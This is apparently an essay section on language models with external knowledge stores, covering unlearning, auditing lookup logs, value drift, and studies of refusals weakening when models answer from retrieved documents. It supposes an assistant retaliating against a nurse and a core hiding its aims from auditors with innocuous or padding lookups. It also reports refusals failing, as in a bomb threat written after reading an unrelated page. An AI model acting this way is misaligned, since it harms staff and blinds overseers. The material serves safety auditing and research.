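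In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) keep everything in one network but record where each document's contribution should be. Each layer has 500 neurons that are active for every document and a shared pool of another 8,000. When the model trains on a Wikipedia article, the article's title determines which 100 neurons from the pool are active.

No one labels which facts belong in which neurons. Every article updates the 500 common neurons, so the next article soon disturbs whatever they learn about an obscure village. The village's own 100 neurons are disturbed much less often and learn its details first, which leaves little training signal for the common neurons to learn them. Facts that appear in many articles build up in the common neurons.

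The researchers did this for about six million articles in a model with a billion weights. To make the model forget an article, they activated the neurons of the most similar article instead. Facts found only in the forgotten article mostly disappeared, while facts shared with others remained, much as if they had retrained the model without it. In another experiment, they switched off the neurons for the Harry Potter books. The model then continued the opening line about the Dursleys of Privet Drive with a story about a city council. When they retrained it on some of the books' text, it regained its knowledge about as slowly as a model that had never seen the books would learn it. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books through NPO recovered within ten training steps.

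Software could record for an auditor which article's neurons were active. The auditor could also compare the model's answers with a source switched on and off to estimate how much that source mattered, though Ghosal and colleagues say this method has yet to be shown reliable. She could not see which fact the model had used, and an operator could not correct an individual fact. The developer also has to decide what counts as a source before training, and the researchers have not tested whether the separation survives post-training.

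It is also hard to delete many articles permanently without damaging the rest. Switching off an article's neurons leaves its facts in the network, where someone with access to the weights could switch the neurons back on. The researchers suggest setting the neurons' weights to zero, but six million articles share the pool, and each neuron serves about 75,000 of them. Erasing one article this way removes about 1% of what the pool holds for the others, and erasing 55 would disable roughly half the pool.

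The table compares all six designs.

| Design | Can people read the request? | Can people read what comes back? | What can an operator change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM | Yes | Yes | One fact |
| Co-LMLM | No | Yes, often only with its source document | One entry, or all entries from a document |
| Memory layers | No | No | The numbers in an unlabelled slot |
| Engram | Yes, but it is only the last few words of the text | No | One fact, with a special editing method |
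| Memory Decoder | There is no separate request | No | The whole memory |
| Natively unlearnable model | Only the name of the source | No | Whether a source is switched on |

### A large model with a separate memory

At least one large model released in 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, uses a design from this table. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes two Engram modules with 196 billion weights in total. The rest of the model has another 552 billion, according to vLLM's guide to running it, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Engram appears to be new in this version, since *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does not list it among the changes to the earlier models.

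The memory can be physically separate from the rest of the model. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running language models, moved the Engram tables from the graphics chips to the computer's ordinary memory. The model generated text at about the same speed, and its answers to 28 test prompts stayed the same.

DeepSeek uses Engram for efficiency. An operator could locate the hardware that holds Engram's tables without knowing what the tables contain. The memory also hasn't made the model's facts dependable. In *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the model still struggles with hallucinations when it works as an agent. Without a version of the same model that lacks Engram, nobody can tell whether the tables reduce the problem.

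### What the log leaves out

Even LMLM, with its readable queries and entries, would leave a lot out of its log, because facts that the core recalls from its weights never appear there. Some of these facts are residual knowledge, but others are in the weights by design. Those include common knowledge and anything that follows from someone's role, such as a firefighter putting out a fire, which Co-LMLM's annotation instructions also exclude. Such facts can matter a great deal. For example, an assistant that wanted to punish the nurse would need to know that people dislike working nights at Christmas, and it would not have to look that up.

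The log also omits the reasoning between lookups. Perhaps the hospital has a rule that a nurse should not work alongside a colleague she has complained about, and that colleague works days throughout December. The assistant would then have looked up the complaint to protect her. An assistant trying to retaliate against her could make the same lookups and produce the same rota.

A core that reasons well could also hide its aims from anyone reading the log. If it had learned that people check its lookups, it could avoid the complaints list and instead look up who had met the personnel department and who had changed wards soon afterwards. Each lookup would seem ordinary for someone planning a rota, and the core could infer from them what the list contains. It could also make hundreds of unnecessary lookups to hide the revealing one. The essay is probably right that lookups are harder to fake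 than written reasoning, but that advantage shrinks as the core gets better at inference.

An auditor can learn more by comparing the two records than by reading either alone. If the written reasoning never mentions a fact that the core looked up, or relies on a specific fact that the core didn't look up, she has a discrepancy to investigate. In the rota case, she would ask why the explanation left out the complaints.

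Neither record directly shows how much weight the assistant gives to fairness, the manager's wishes or the nurse's welfare. To find out, the auditor would have to compare its decisions across many cases. She could invent 100 pairs of nurses who differ only in whether they have complained, ask for a rota for each pair, and count who gets the worst shifts. She would also need cases with and without the rule about separating colleagues, because an assistant that follows the rule and one that retaliates would behave differently without it.

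## What would it mean for values to stay the same while facts change?

If the hospital's assistant recommends a treatment in March and advises against it in April, an auditor needs to know whether the facts changed or the values did. Decision theory has a simple way to separate them. The agent works out how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, then picks the action a with the highest expected value:

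EV(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome s, and U(s) is the value of that outcome. The proposed system would get the probabilities from the external store and the values from the core's weights.

Suppose a treatment has a benefit worth 1 and can cause a side effect that costs 10. Doing nothing is worth 0.

| Stored risk of the side effect | Expected value of treatment | Advice |
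|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.9 | Recommend it |
| 20% | 1 − 0.20 × 10 = −1 | Advise against it |

The decision changes, but the assistant still counts the side effect as a harm of 10. The switch happens at a risk of 10%, where the expected harm equals the benefit.

Value drift would be a change in the 10, the weight the assistant gives to the harm. If the weight rose to 200, the assistant would advise against the treatment even at a 1% risk, and the patient would hear the same advice as if the risk had gone up. If the weight fell to 2, the assistant would recommend the treatment at a 20% risk, where it used to advise against it. It would still recommend the treatment at a 1% risk, so an auditor who tested only that case would miss the drift.

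*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that play games with a partner. How much a move is worth depends on what the partner will probably do next, so it can change while the player's preferences stay fixed. Similarly, an assistant's preference for a particular antibiotic is usually a conclusion from the facts, and it should change when they do.

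### One network does both jobs

A language model has no component that holds the number 10. The same network processes the stored risk, determines how much weight to give it and generates the advice. A new entry could therefore change the weight the model gives a side effect as well as its estimate of how likely the side effect is.

But a valuation can be stable without having its own component, as long as the model chooses as if it had one. Those choices can be partly random, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) sets out a way to describe such agents in terms of beliefs and preferences.

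The evidence that models behave this way is better for beliefs than for values. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They asked about each case with 16 different prompts and used some of the answers to infer a single number for how likely the model thought the disease was. They then predicted the other answers from that number. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time.

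Some of the prompts expressed the same trade-off in three ways: an instruction to act if the probability was above 10%, a statement that a missed case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that would win nine points or lose one. All three imply a threshold of 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. Weaker models often required a higher probability before taking the bet, but the strongest models showed little of this effect. However, because these prompts supplied the trade-off, they tested whether a model could apply a given valuation, not whether it had a stable one of its own.

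In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. But they also report a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so consistent answers about outcomes may not reveal what a model will do. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can reason well and still choose incoherently. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no fixed valuation explains its choices.

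The experiment most relevant to an external store is in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models details of patients who might have conditions such as diabetes or heart disease. The models estimated the probability of the disease and, in a separate conversation, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then calculated the relative penalties for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's choices. The choices implied by these penalties matched 61–82% of a model's decisions, depending on the model.

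When the researchers then added a probability to the prompt, the models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. If the probability had changed only the models' beliefs, the implied costs would have stayed the same. The models deferred less even when the probability was their own earlier estimate, so new information about the patient can't be the whole explanation.

The hospital could have the same problem, because a lookup also puts a number into the context. But Yamin and colleagues compared prompts with a number to prompts without one, whereas the hospital's table would supply a number every month. Their results don't show whether the costs would also shift when a stored 1% becomes 20%. Some models also deferred almost every case in the original version, which makes it hard to estimate the cost they assigned to a deferral.

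An operator might try to prevent drift by writing the trade-off into the store. When Yamin and colleagues put the desired costs in the prompt, the implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning and 25% for GPT-5 with very little.

### When values attach to concepts

Some researchers who look to the brain for ideas about AI think that it builds a model of the world out of concepts, and that some of those concepts come to feel good or bad. In their view, human values aren't a list of scores for outcomes, because a plan seems attractive or worrying depending on which concepts it brings to mind.

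If a core's values work like this, moving facts out of the weights could leave the core with the right value but unable to recognise that it applies, as in the case of the husband who asked about his wife's appointment. For example, a core that is careful about seizures may treat "hyponatraemia" in the pharmacy's table as another mild side effect if its weights no longer contain the fact that the word means low sodium, which can cause seizures.

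The developers could leave common medical concepts in the weights, just as LMLM and Co-LMLM keep general knowledge there. The pharmacist could also write entries using concepts already in the weights, such as "low sodium, which can cause seizures". That works for any consequence she thinks to mention.

The same account of the brain also suggests an advantage of the split. People's concepts keep changing as they learn, and their values can change with them. Someone who often hears a group mentioned in crime stories may come to distrust its members without learning anything about how many are criminals. A core whose weights stay fixed doesn't build up such associations from its store. Unflattering entries might affect its answer while they are in the context, but the effect doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

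### Words that describe and judge

The expected-value picture also assumes that people can write down the facts without making a judgement. Calling someone cruel both criticises them and gives some idea of what they did, so philosophers call cruelty a "thick" concept. "Bad" is a "thin" concept because it expresses a judgement with hardly any description.

Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that nobody can split "cruel" into a neutral description and a separate judgement. "Causing deep suffering" fails as the description because surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthesia and were not normally cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may also be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Putnam thinks that to use the word well, a person must at least be able to imagine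 how things look to someone who cares about cruelty.

The philosopher R. M. Hare disagreed about some of these words. In his example, a boy hits a classmate who spat in his face. The teacher tells the boy that this was rude, and he later says to the classmate with a grin, "I will grant you that, it was rude." Hare argues that the boy could call the act rude without condemning it. Putnam replies that the boy may have thought rudeness was wrong in general but deserved in this case.

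The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka's position, which falls between these two. They suggest that calling a distribution "just" means calling it good because of certain features of how it shares things out, without specifying which features. The description and the judgement are then separate parts of the meaning, but a person still can't know which distributions are just without judging which features are good. A store that held only the descriptive part would not contain enough information for the core to determine when to apply the word.

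The hospital doesn't need to settle this debate, because it only has to describe one case, not find a neutral definition of cruelty that covers them all. Instead of "her son is cruel to her", a nurse can write that he locked away the patient's walking frame three times after she asked to visit her sister. The core can then judge whether he was cruel. But the nurse still decides which details to include, and the son would look different if the nurse added that his mother had fallen on the ice that morning.

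### When a goal no longer fits the world

An agent's goal can become undefined when its model of what exists changes, as de Blanc pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its programmers replace its physics with a quantum theory that doesn't include atoms, the agent no longer has a definition of its goal.

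De Blanc's partial solution is to translate each state in the new account back into the old one:

U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

Here φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t. A program looks for the translation that lets each account predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers it has five. The program matches the old ends to the new ones and splits the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models of the world.

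Medicine has had changes of this kind. Doctors once treated a permanently stopped heart as the sign of death. Then ventilators allowed a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Suppose an assistant had the goal of keeping patients alive and an old table with one column for "alive". If a new table listed heart and brain separately, the assistant would have no clear way to apply its goal. A translation that counted such a patient as half alive might predict the old records well, but it wouldn't settle what the hospital should care about.

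*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a concept can be translated between two accounts of the world. Roughly, different parts of the world must each carry the same information, and that information must explain everything they have in common. Temperature in a still room is a good candidate, because thermometers at either end give the same reading. Such concepts don't always exist, and it is far from clear that "alive" is one.

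Most updates to a store don't raise this problem. Changing the recorded risk of bleeding from 1% to 20% doesn't change what bleeding is. The core also reads every entry using concepts in its weights, which an edit to the store doesn't replace. The danger is greater when developers retrain the core or an operator redesigns the table. Someone then has to decide how the old goals apply.

### Which entries can an operator swap?

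These problems affect some entries much more than others. The table sorts entries by how likely changing them is to interfere with the core's values. Even an entry of a kind that is unlikely to interfere can be false.

| Kind of entry | Example | Can an operator swap it safely? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | "This drug causes bleeding in 1% of patients" | Yes, after checking that it is accurate |
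| Norm or law | "Pharmacists may prescribe this antibiotic from 1 May" | Usually, if the entry names the authority behind the rule |
| Contested classification | "This patient is drug-seeking" | Only with the evidence and the name of whoever made the judgement |
| Fact about the AI itself | "Nobody reads this assistant's answers" | Not without testing its behaviour again |

A change in the law should change what the assistant treats as permitted, but not what it regards as harmful. Suppose a new entry reads "Hospital policy lets staff withhold a diagnosis if the family asks". The core can treat this as a fact about the hospital and still weigh it against the patient's wish to know. If the entry instead reads "It is right to withhold a diagnosis if the family asks", the operator has put a value in external memory, where it competes with the values in the weights.

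Facts about the AI itself are the hardest to classify. If the assistant becomes careless after reading that nobody checks its answers, its values may not have changed. Perhaps the new fact only exposed that it had always cared about nothing but approval. But a memory entry that describes the assistant as a ruthless negotiator might lead the core to act out a different character, with different priorities. An auditor who saw only the answers could easily confuse the two cases.

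### A test with matched pairs

An auditor could adapt Yamin and colleagues' method to check whether values stay the same when the store changes. Nobody appears to have run the design proposed below on a system with an external store.

1. The auditor writes a set of cases in which a treatment has a fixed benefit and one possible side effect. The store supplies the risk.
2. She makes copies of the March store in which only that risk differs, and runs each case 100 times with each copy.
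3. She finds the risk at which the assistant recommends the treatment half the time. Dividing 1 by this risk gives the trade-off rate, or how many times worse the side effect is than the benefit is good. If the assistant switches at 10%, the rate is 10.
4. She repeats the test with the April store, after setting the risks in each copy to match those in its March partner.

The next table shows invented results for an assistant whose rate doubled between March and April. In this example, the assistant's choices are slightly random, so it switches gradually.

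| Stored risk | Recommendations out of 100, March (rate 10) | Recommendations out of 100, April (rate 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 95 |
| 5% | 92 | 50 |
| 10% | 50 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 |

The assistant's behaviour barely changes at 2% and 20%, so the auditor needs to test risks near the point where it switches. She should also run the March test twice to see how much the rate varies by chance.

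The rate could change even if the values didn't. For example, the April store might contain a new entry reporting that the side effect is permanent, which is a good reason to give it more weight. The auditor therefore has to keep everything relevant to the severity of the side effect or the size of the benefit the same in both stores. She also has to word the risk the same way, because adding a number was enough to change the implied costs in Yamin and colleagues' experiment.

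The assistant might also discount what is in the store. If it learned in training that the drug is safe, it may treat a stored risk of 20% as if it were 5%, and the rate will look too low. The auditor can check for this by asking it to estimate the patient's risk. Smolin and Wilder found that for the best models, one such estimate predicted the other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined did. Their models' estimates also varied with the reasoning that came before them, so she should ask for the estimate following the same reasoning that led to the recommendation.

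Asking the assistant for its trade-off rate would be quicker but much less reliable. When Yamin and colleagues asked models what costs they were using, the answers matched only 24–60% of their decisions.

An auditor who finds a constant rate for one side effect learns little about how the assistant weighs privacy against convenience, or honesty against a patient's comfort, so each of these trade-offs needs its own set of cases. Some values shouldn't have a rate. The assistant should refuse to help a man poison his wife however large a benefit the store lists, so there is no switching point to measure, and the auditor would have to look for entries that make it stop refusing.

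## Do refusals hold when a model answers from retrieved documents?

Researchers have measured the refusal of harmful requests, with and without outside facts, more often than any other trained disposition. They ask a model harmful questions, ask them again with documents in its context, and count how often it helps each time. The weights are the same both times, so any change must come from the documents or the instructions that accompany them.

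These experiments used ordinary models with RAG or a search tool attached. None was trained to keep its facts in an external store, so the results are only indirect evidence about an assistant like the hospital's.

### Harmless documents, harmful answers

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered every question twice, once without retrieved documents and once with instructions to use only the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question. Llama Guard 2, a classifier model, labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

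Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with documents than without them. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 risk categories when answering from memory, and in all 16 with documents.

Two other models checked the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs for harmful answers that a model could have repeated. They found none in 94.7% of the sets of five paragraphs, even though Wikipedia has articles on malware and explosives. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

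| Model | From memory | With safe documents | With at least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents led to unsafe answers more often than safe documents did, but they were so rare that about four in five of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed safe documents. The last column probably exaggerates the effect of unsafe documents, because most of them were about malware, which was already one of Llama-3-8B's weakest subjects.

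An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe documents, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless material for a harmful purpose. For example, one model used an article on why people deny climate change and how to answer them to write a misleading speech denying climate change. In other cases, the model ignored its instructions and added harmful details from its own weights that it would not have revealed without the documents.

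In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let five small models decide when to search. The table shows the share of requests the models refused in one of two sets of harmful requests.

| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 96% | 68% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 79% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 81% | 79% |
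| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% |

A model that stops refusing can still give a harmless reply. On a five-point scale where 5 is safest, Llama's answers to these requests dropped only from 4.96 to 4.81 with retrieval from Wikipedia. Some bias scores changed much more. Gemma's fell from 4.83 to 2.22 on questions that invite stereotypes.

Yu and colleagues also write that models with retrieval often behave less safely than "uncensored" models, whose weights have been edited to remove their refusals. Their results support this for some of the bias tests but rarely for harmful requests. The uncensored Qwen refused 6% of the requests in the table, far fewer than the normal Qwen refused with web access.

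Instructing models to consider safety before searching and answering had mixed effects. When the models searched Wikipedia, the instructions raised Qwen's refusal rate from 68% to 84% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 85% to 76%. Web access did not significantly change the safety of Llama's answers to 250 harmless prompts.

### Does the page have to contain the answer?

In both studies, a search engine chose the documents, so the researchers could not control what the model read. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves. They tested five open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, under four conditions: no documents, random harmless articles, articles on the right topic that lacked the answer, and a set that included the answer. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

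| Model | No documents | Random | On topic, no answer | Answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |

These figures measure accuracy, and accurate answers are not always harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured harmfulness separately, by majority vote among three safety classifiers. Averaged over all models and conditions, about 24% of the answers were accurate and 17% were judged harmful. Some of the accurate answers only described historical events. Others gave real help but described it as educational, and the classifiers did not flag them. The classifiers also often disagreed, so differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact rates.

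Judged harmfulness followed a similar pattern. It was highest for every model when the documents contained the answer, and random documents gave the safest results overall. With articles on the right topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral scored no higher than they did with no documents, while Phi scored slightly higher and Qwen clearly higher. In one example, Qwen wrote that the documents did not contain what the user wanted, then supplied it from memory.

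Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, which ranged from warnings against the request to instructions for carrying it out. Eight open models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, opened a page and used it to answer. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full help).

| What the model read | Average harmfulness |
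|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated topic | 1.72 |
| A relevant page that opposes the behaviour | 2.25 |
| A relevant neutral page | 2.71 |
| A relevant page that enables the behaviour | 2.91 |

The paper's headline figure, that safety-oriented pages increase harmful compliance by 25%, comes from the rise from 1.80 to 2.25. It does not mean that the models helped with 25% more requests. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts, and would be 56% if a full refusal scored 0 instead of 1. A more intuitive measure is the share of answers rated 3 or higher, which rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% across all the relevant pages.

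Much of the harmful detail in these answers was not in the pages the models had read. One page was a guide for fire wardens on evacuating a building and reporting incidents. After reading it, a model wrote a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page. When the researchers masked words specific to the harmful subject but kept a page's disapproving tone, the models went back to refusing. Nawal and colleagues conclude that a relevant page activates knowledge already in the weights, whatever the page's tone.

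This seems to conflict with *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where most models were no more harmful with on-topic articles than with no articles. The choice of models explains part of the difference. Half of the eight models that read the warnings were from the Qwen2.5 family, and their scores rose by an average of 0.70. The other four models' scores rose by an average of 0.20, though Gemma's fell slightly. Qwen was also the exception in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where it was more harmful with on-topic articles.

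The requests also differed. *RAG-Safety-Bench* uses requests for specific facts, so the model often has nothing to report if the retrieved article lacks the fact, whereas it can write a threat without looking anything up.

### Why would documents weaken a refusal?

The largest effects come from new information. When the answer was in the documents, Llama-3.1-8B gave it more than six times as often as it had from memory. Most documents a search returns do not contain the answer, but many of these documents still made models less safe.

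One possible explanation is that the extra text alone distracts the model from its safety training. Yu and colleagues found that a single document caused most of the drop in refusals, and that retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds of searching added little to it. Better searching didn't make the drop worse. An and colleagues also found an effect from one document, but in their experiment more documents made unsafe answers more likely.

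Refusals become erratic in much longer contexts. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful tasks for AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens of text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, though the results section describes a smaller fall. At that length Grok also failed at harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate did not make it more useful for harmful ones. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate with more padding. A few retrieved paragraphs are far shorter than this, so length is unlikely to be the main reason refusals change in RAG.

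The relevance of retrieved pages matters more than how they are delivered. In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, unrelated pages were delivered in the same way as relevant ones and did not raise harmfulness. However, an unrelated page also lets the model avoid answering without refusing, because it can truthfully reply that the page does not cover the question. Tests with random documents could therefore miss a drop in the model's willingness to refuse.

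A model may also treat the request as a finding and summarising task. An and colleagues point out that safety training mostly uses direct questions, while in RAG the model has to extract whatever is useful from a text. Nawal and colleagues tested the related idea that a model is less likely to refuse once it has begun to act on a request. In one version of their system, the model fetched the page before it received the harmful request, and average harmfulness fell from 2.66 to 2.44. With no page it was 1.80, so about three quarters of the increase from adding a page remained.

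The best explanation for why retrieved documents can weaken refusals combines three effects. A relevant text primes the model on the harmful subject, and the task of answering from it pushes the model towards a reply. If the text contains the answer, replying is also easy. The size of each effect depends heavily on the model.

A model's refusals can weaken without value drift. If the model learns that something is in a public encyclopedia, it might reasonably conclude that refusing to repeat it prevents less harm. But that does not explain why a page of warnings would make a model supply harmful details that the page leaves out. In that case, the page seems to have changed how the model weighed caution against helpfulness, at least while it remained in context.

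### Larger and newer models

Nawal and colleagues repeated their test of warning pages on six commercial models, leaving out requests that involved copyright.

| Model | Rise in harmfulness with a warning page |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.61 |

Three of the six barely changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the most robust model in the study by An and colleagues. Good safety training can evidently still work when a model answers from retrieved documents, but commercial models don't necessarily have it.

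Refusals seem to hold better in larger models, though not reliably. Among the open Qwen models, warning pages raised harmfulness by 0.97 at 14 billion weights and by 0.18 at 32 billion. Yu and colleagues tested Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion weights and found that the larger ones were generally safer, but models of every size became less safe when they could search.

None of the four studies covers the leading models of late 2026. *RAG-Safety-Bench* left out commercial models because its questions would have violated their terms of service. But for a small core, old results on small models may be more relevant than new results on the largest ones. Karpathy's proposed core has about a billion weights, fewer than any of the models in the tables above. A small core made today could have much better safety training than those models had, but its developers could not assume that it would be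 as robust as Claude.

### Unable or unwilling?

Gemma-7B was among the safest models in the study by An and colleagues, and it gave unsafe answers slightly less often when it was given safe documents. It looked safe partly because it was bad at finding answers in the documents. When the researchers gave it harmless questions along with documents that contained the answers, it refused 22.2% of the questions and answered only 42.5% correctly, while the other ten models answered 64–78% correctly.

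*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) classifies refusals in training data by whether the model cannot answer or should not. When given random documents, the models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* often replied that the documents did not contain the information, whereas without documents they were more likely to object to the request. Both replies withhold the information, but a user who is told that the documents lack it has a reason to look for better ones.

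The distinction also affects what the jump from 6.4% to 41.3% for Llama-3.1-8B means. Roughly,

correct harmful answers = share the model can answer × share of those it is willing to answer

Llama correctly answered 87.8% of a set of harmless questions when its documents contained the answers. If it was equally able to answer the harmful questions, it answered 47% (41.3 / 87.8) of those it could. Without documents, the same rate would produce the observed score of 6.4% if Llama could answer just under 14% of the questions. The rise from 6.4% to 41.3% could therefore come entirely from new information, with no change in how often Llama refuses questions it can answer.

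This calculation shows only that accuracy can't establish whether models became more willing. The harmless questions came from a different benchmark and were not matched for difficulty, and for Ministral the same division gives an impossible willingness of 107%. The increases that followed safe documents and warning pages are better evidence of greater willingness.

A core with few facts in its weights would make this problem worse. With its store switched off, it would be unable to answer most harmful questions, so it could get an excellent safety score without any disposition to refuse. Connecting the pharmacy's table would then be like moving from the random documents to the ones with the answer, since a poisoner could learn what to use from the same row that is meant to warn a patient.

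The hospital should therefore test refusals with the table connected and the relevant row in it. An auditor could write pairs of questions that need the same row, one from a daughter worried about her father's medicines and one from a man who has made clear that he wants to hurt his father. An assistant that answers the daughter correctly but refuses the man because of his intent is unwilling to help him. If it finds nothing for either of them, the auditor has learned only that the lookup failed.

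Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety overlap inside the network. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of closely matched questions for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. A set might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, which no model can know, and the phone number of a real private person, which a model should not give out. Each set also had two similar questions that the model should answer.

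The researchers measured how the network's activity changed between questions it answered and questions it refused, either for safety or for lack of knowledge. The changes pointed in similar directions for both kinds of refusal, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were closest (1 would mean identical). A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised refusals for lack of knowledge 80–86% of the time. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The two kinds of refusal differed mainly in the later layers.

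When Son and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests first and unanswerable questions afterwards, the models lost much of their general ability. Training in the opposite order preserved it. This could matter for a core that often has to admit ignorance. A developer who trains a core to say "the table has no entry" would need to check how that training affects its other refusals.

### Safety training with retrieved text

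If models refuse less in RAG because their safety training didn't include it, developers could add it. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) did this with two Qwen2.5 models that could search Wikipedia. They trained the models on a mix of about 79,000 ordinary questions and 12,000 harmful requests, using reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward.

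A correct answer to an ordinary question earned a reward. For a harmful request, apart from an overall scaling factor and penalties for bad formatting, the reward was

R = final score + 0.01 × Σₜ 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ v(qₜ)

The final score was −1.5 for an unsafe answer and between 1 and 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it was. A model could score higher by explaining the law or suggesting a safe alternative than by flatly refusing. The second term scored the model's searches, where qₜ is the t-th query and v is 1 for a safe query and −3.5 for an unsafe one. The training objective left out the retrieved text, much as LMLM's mask leaves out returned values.

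The table gives results for the model with 7 billion weights. The first two columns show the share of harmful answers to two sets of mostly direct requests, and the third shows the share for requests disguised to get past refusals.

| System | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming (disguised) | Correct on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
| Search, no extra training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% |
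| Search, trained only for accuracy | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| Search, trained for accuracy and safety | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% |

Training for accuracy alone made the model more harmful, which fits the idea that a habit of answering from documents weakens refusals. Training for both accuracy and safety cut harmful answers by more than 90% without reducing accuracy on TriviaQA. It also made the model much safer than it had been without search.

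These results somewhat overstate how well refusals hold, because the disguised test requests came from the same collection as the safety training data, and the model that judged the test answers had also supplied the training rewards. The smaller Qwen, with 3 billion weights, still gave harmful answers to 14–15% of the direct requests and 49% of the disguised ones. Model size may matter here too, which would be a problem for a very small core.

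Filters outside the model had much less effect. Removing unsafe documents from the search results lowered the rate on the first set only from 32.4% to 31.7%, and blocking unsafe queries lowered it to 30.5%. Nawal and colleagues found that a filter flagged 39.4% of the web pages that directly enabled harm. It performed much better when given both the request and the page, but its output then depended mostly on the request.

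Other researchers have corrected the model before it reaches its final answer. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds the step at which a search starts to go wrong and trains the model to prefer a safer step. It uses about 10,000 questions and requests, far fewer than *SafeSearch*, and reports a good balance of safety and usefulness. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) finds that training a model to search makes its queries less safe under stress tests, and that a penalty during training can prevent this without reducing accuracy.

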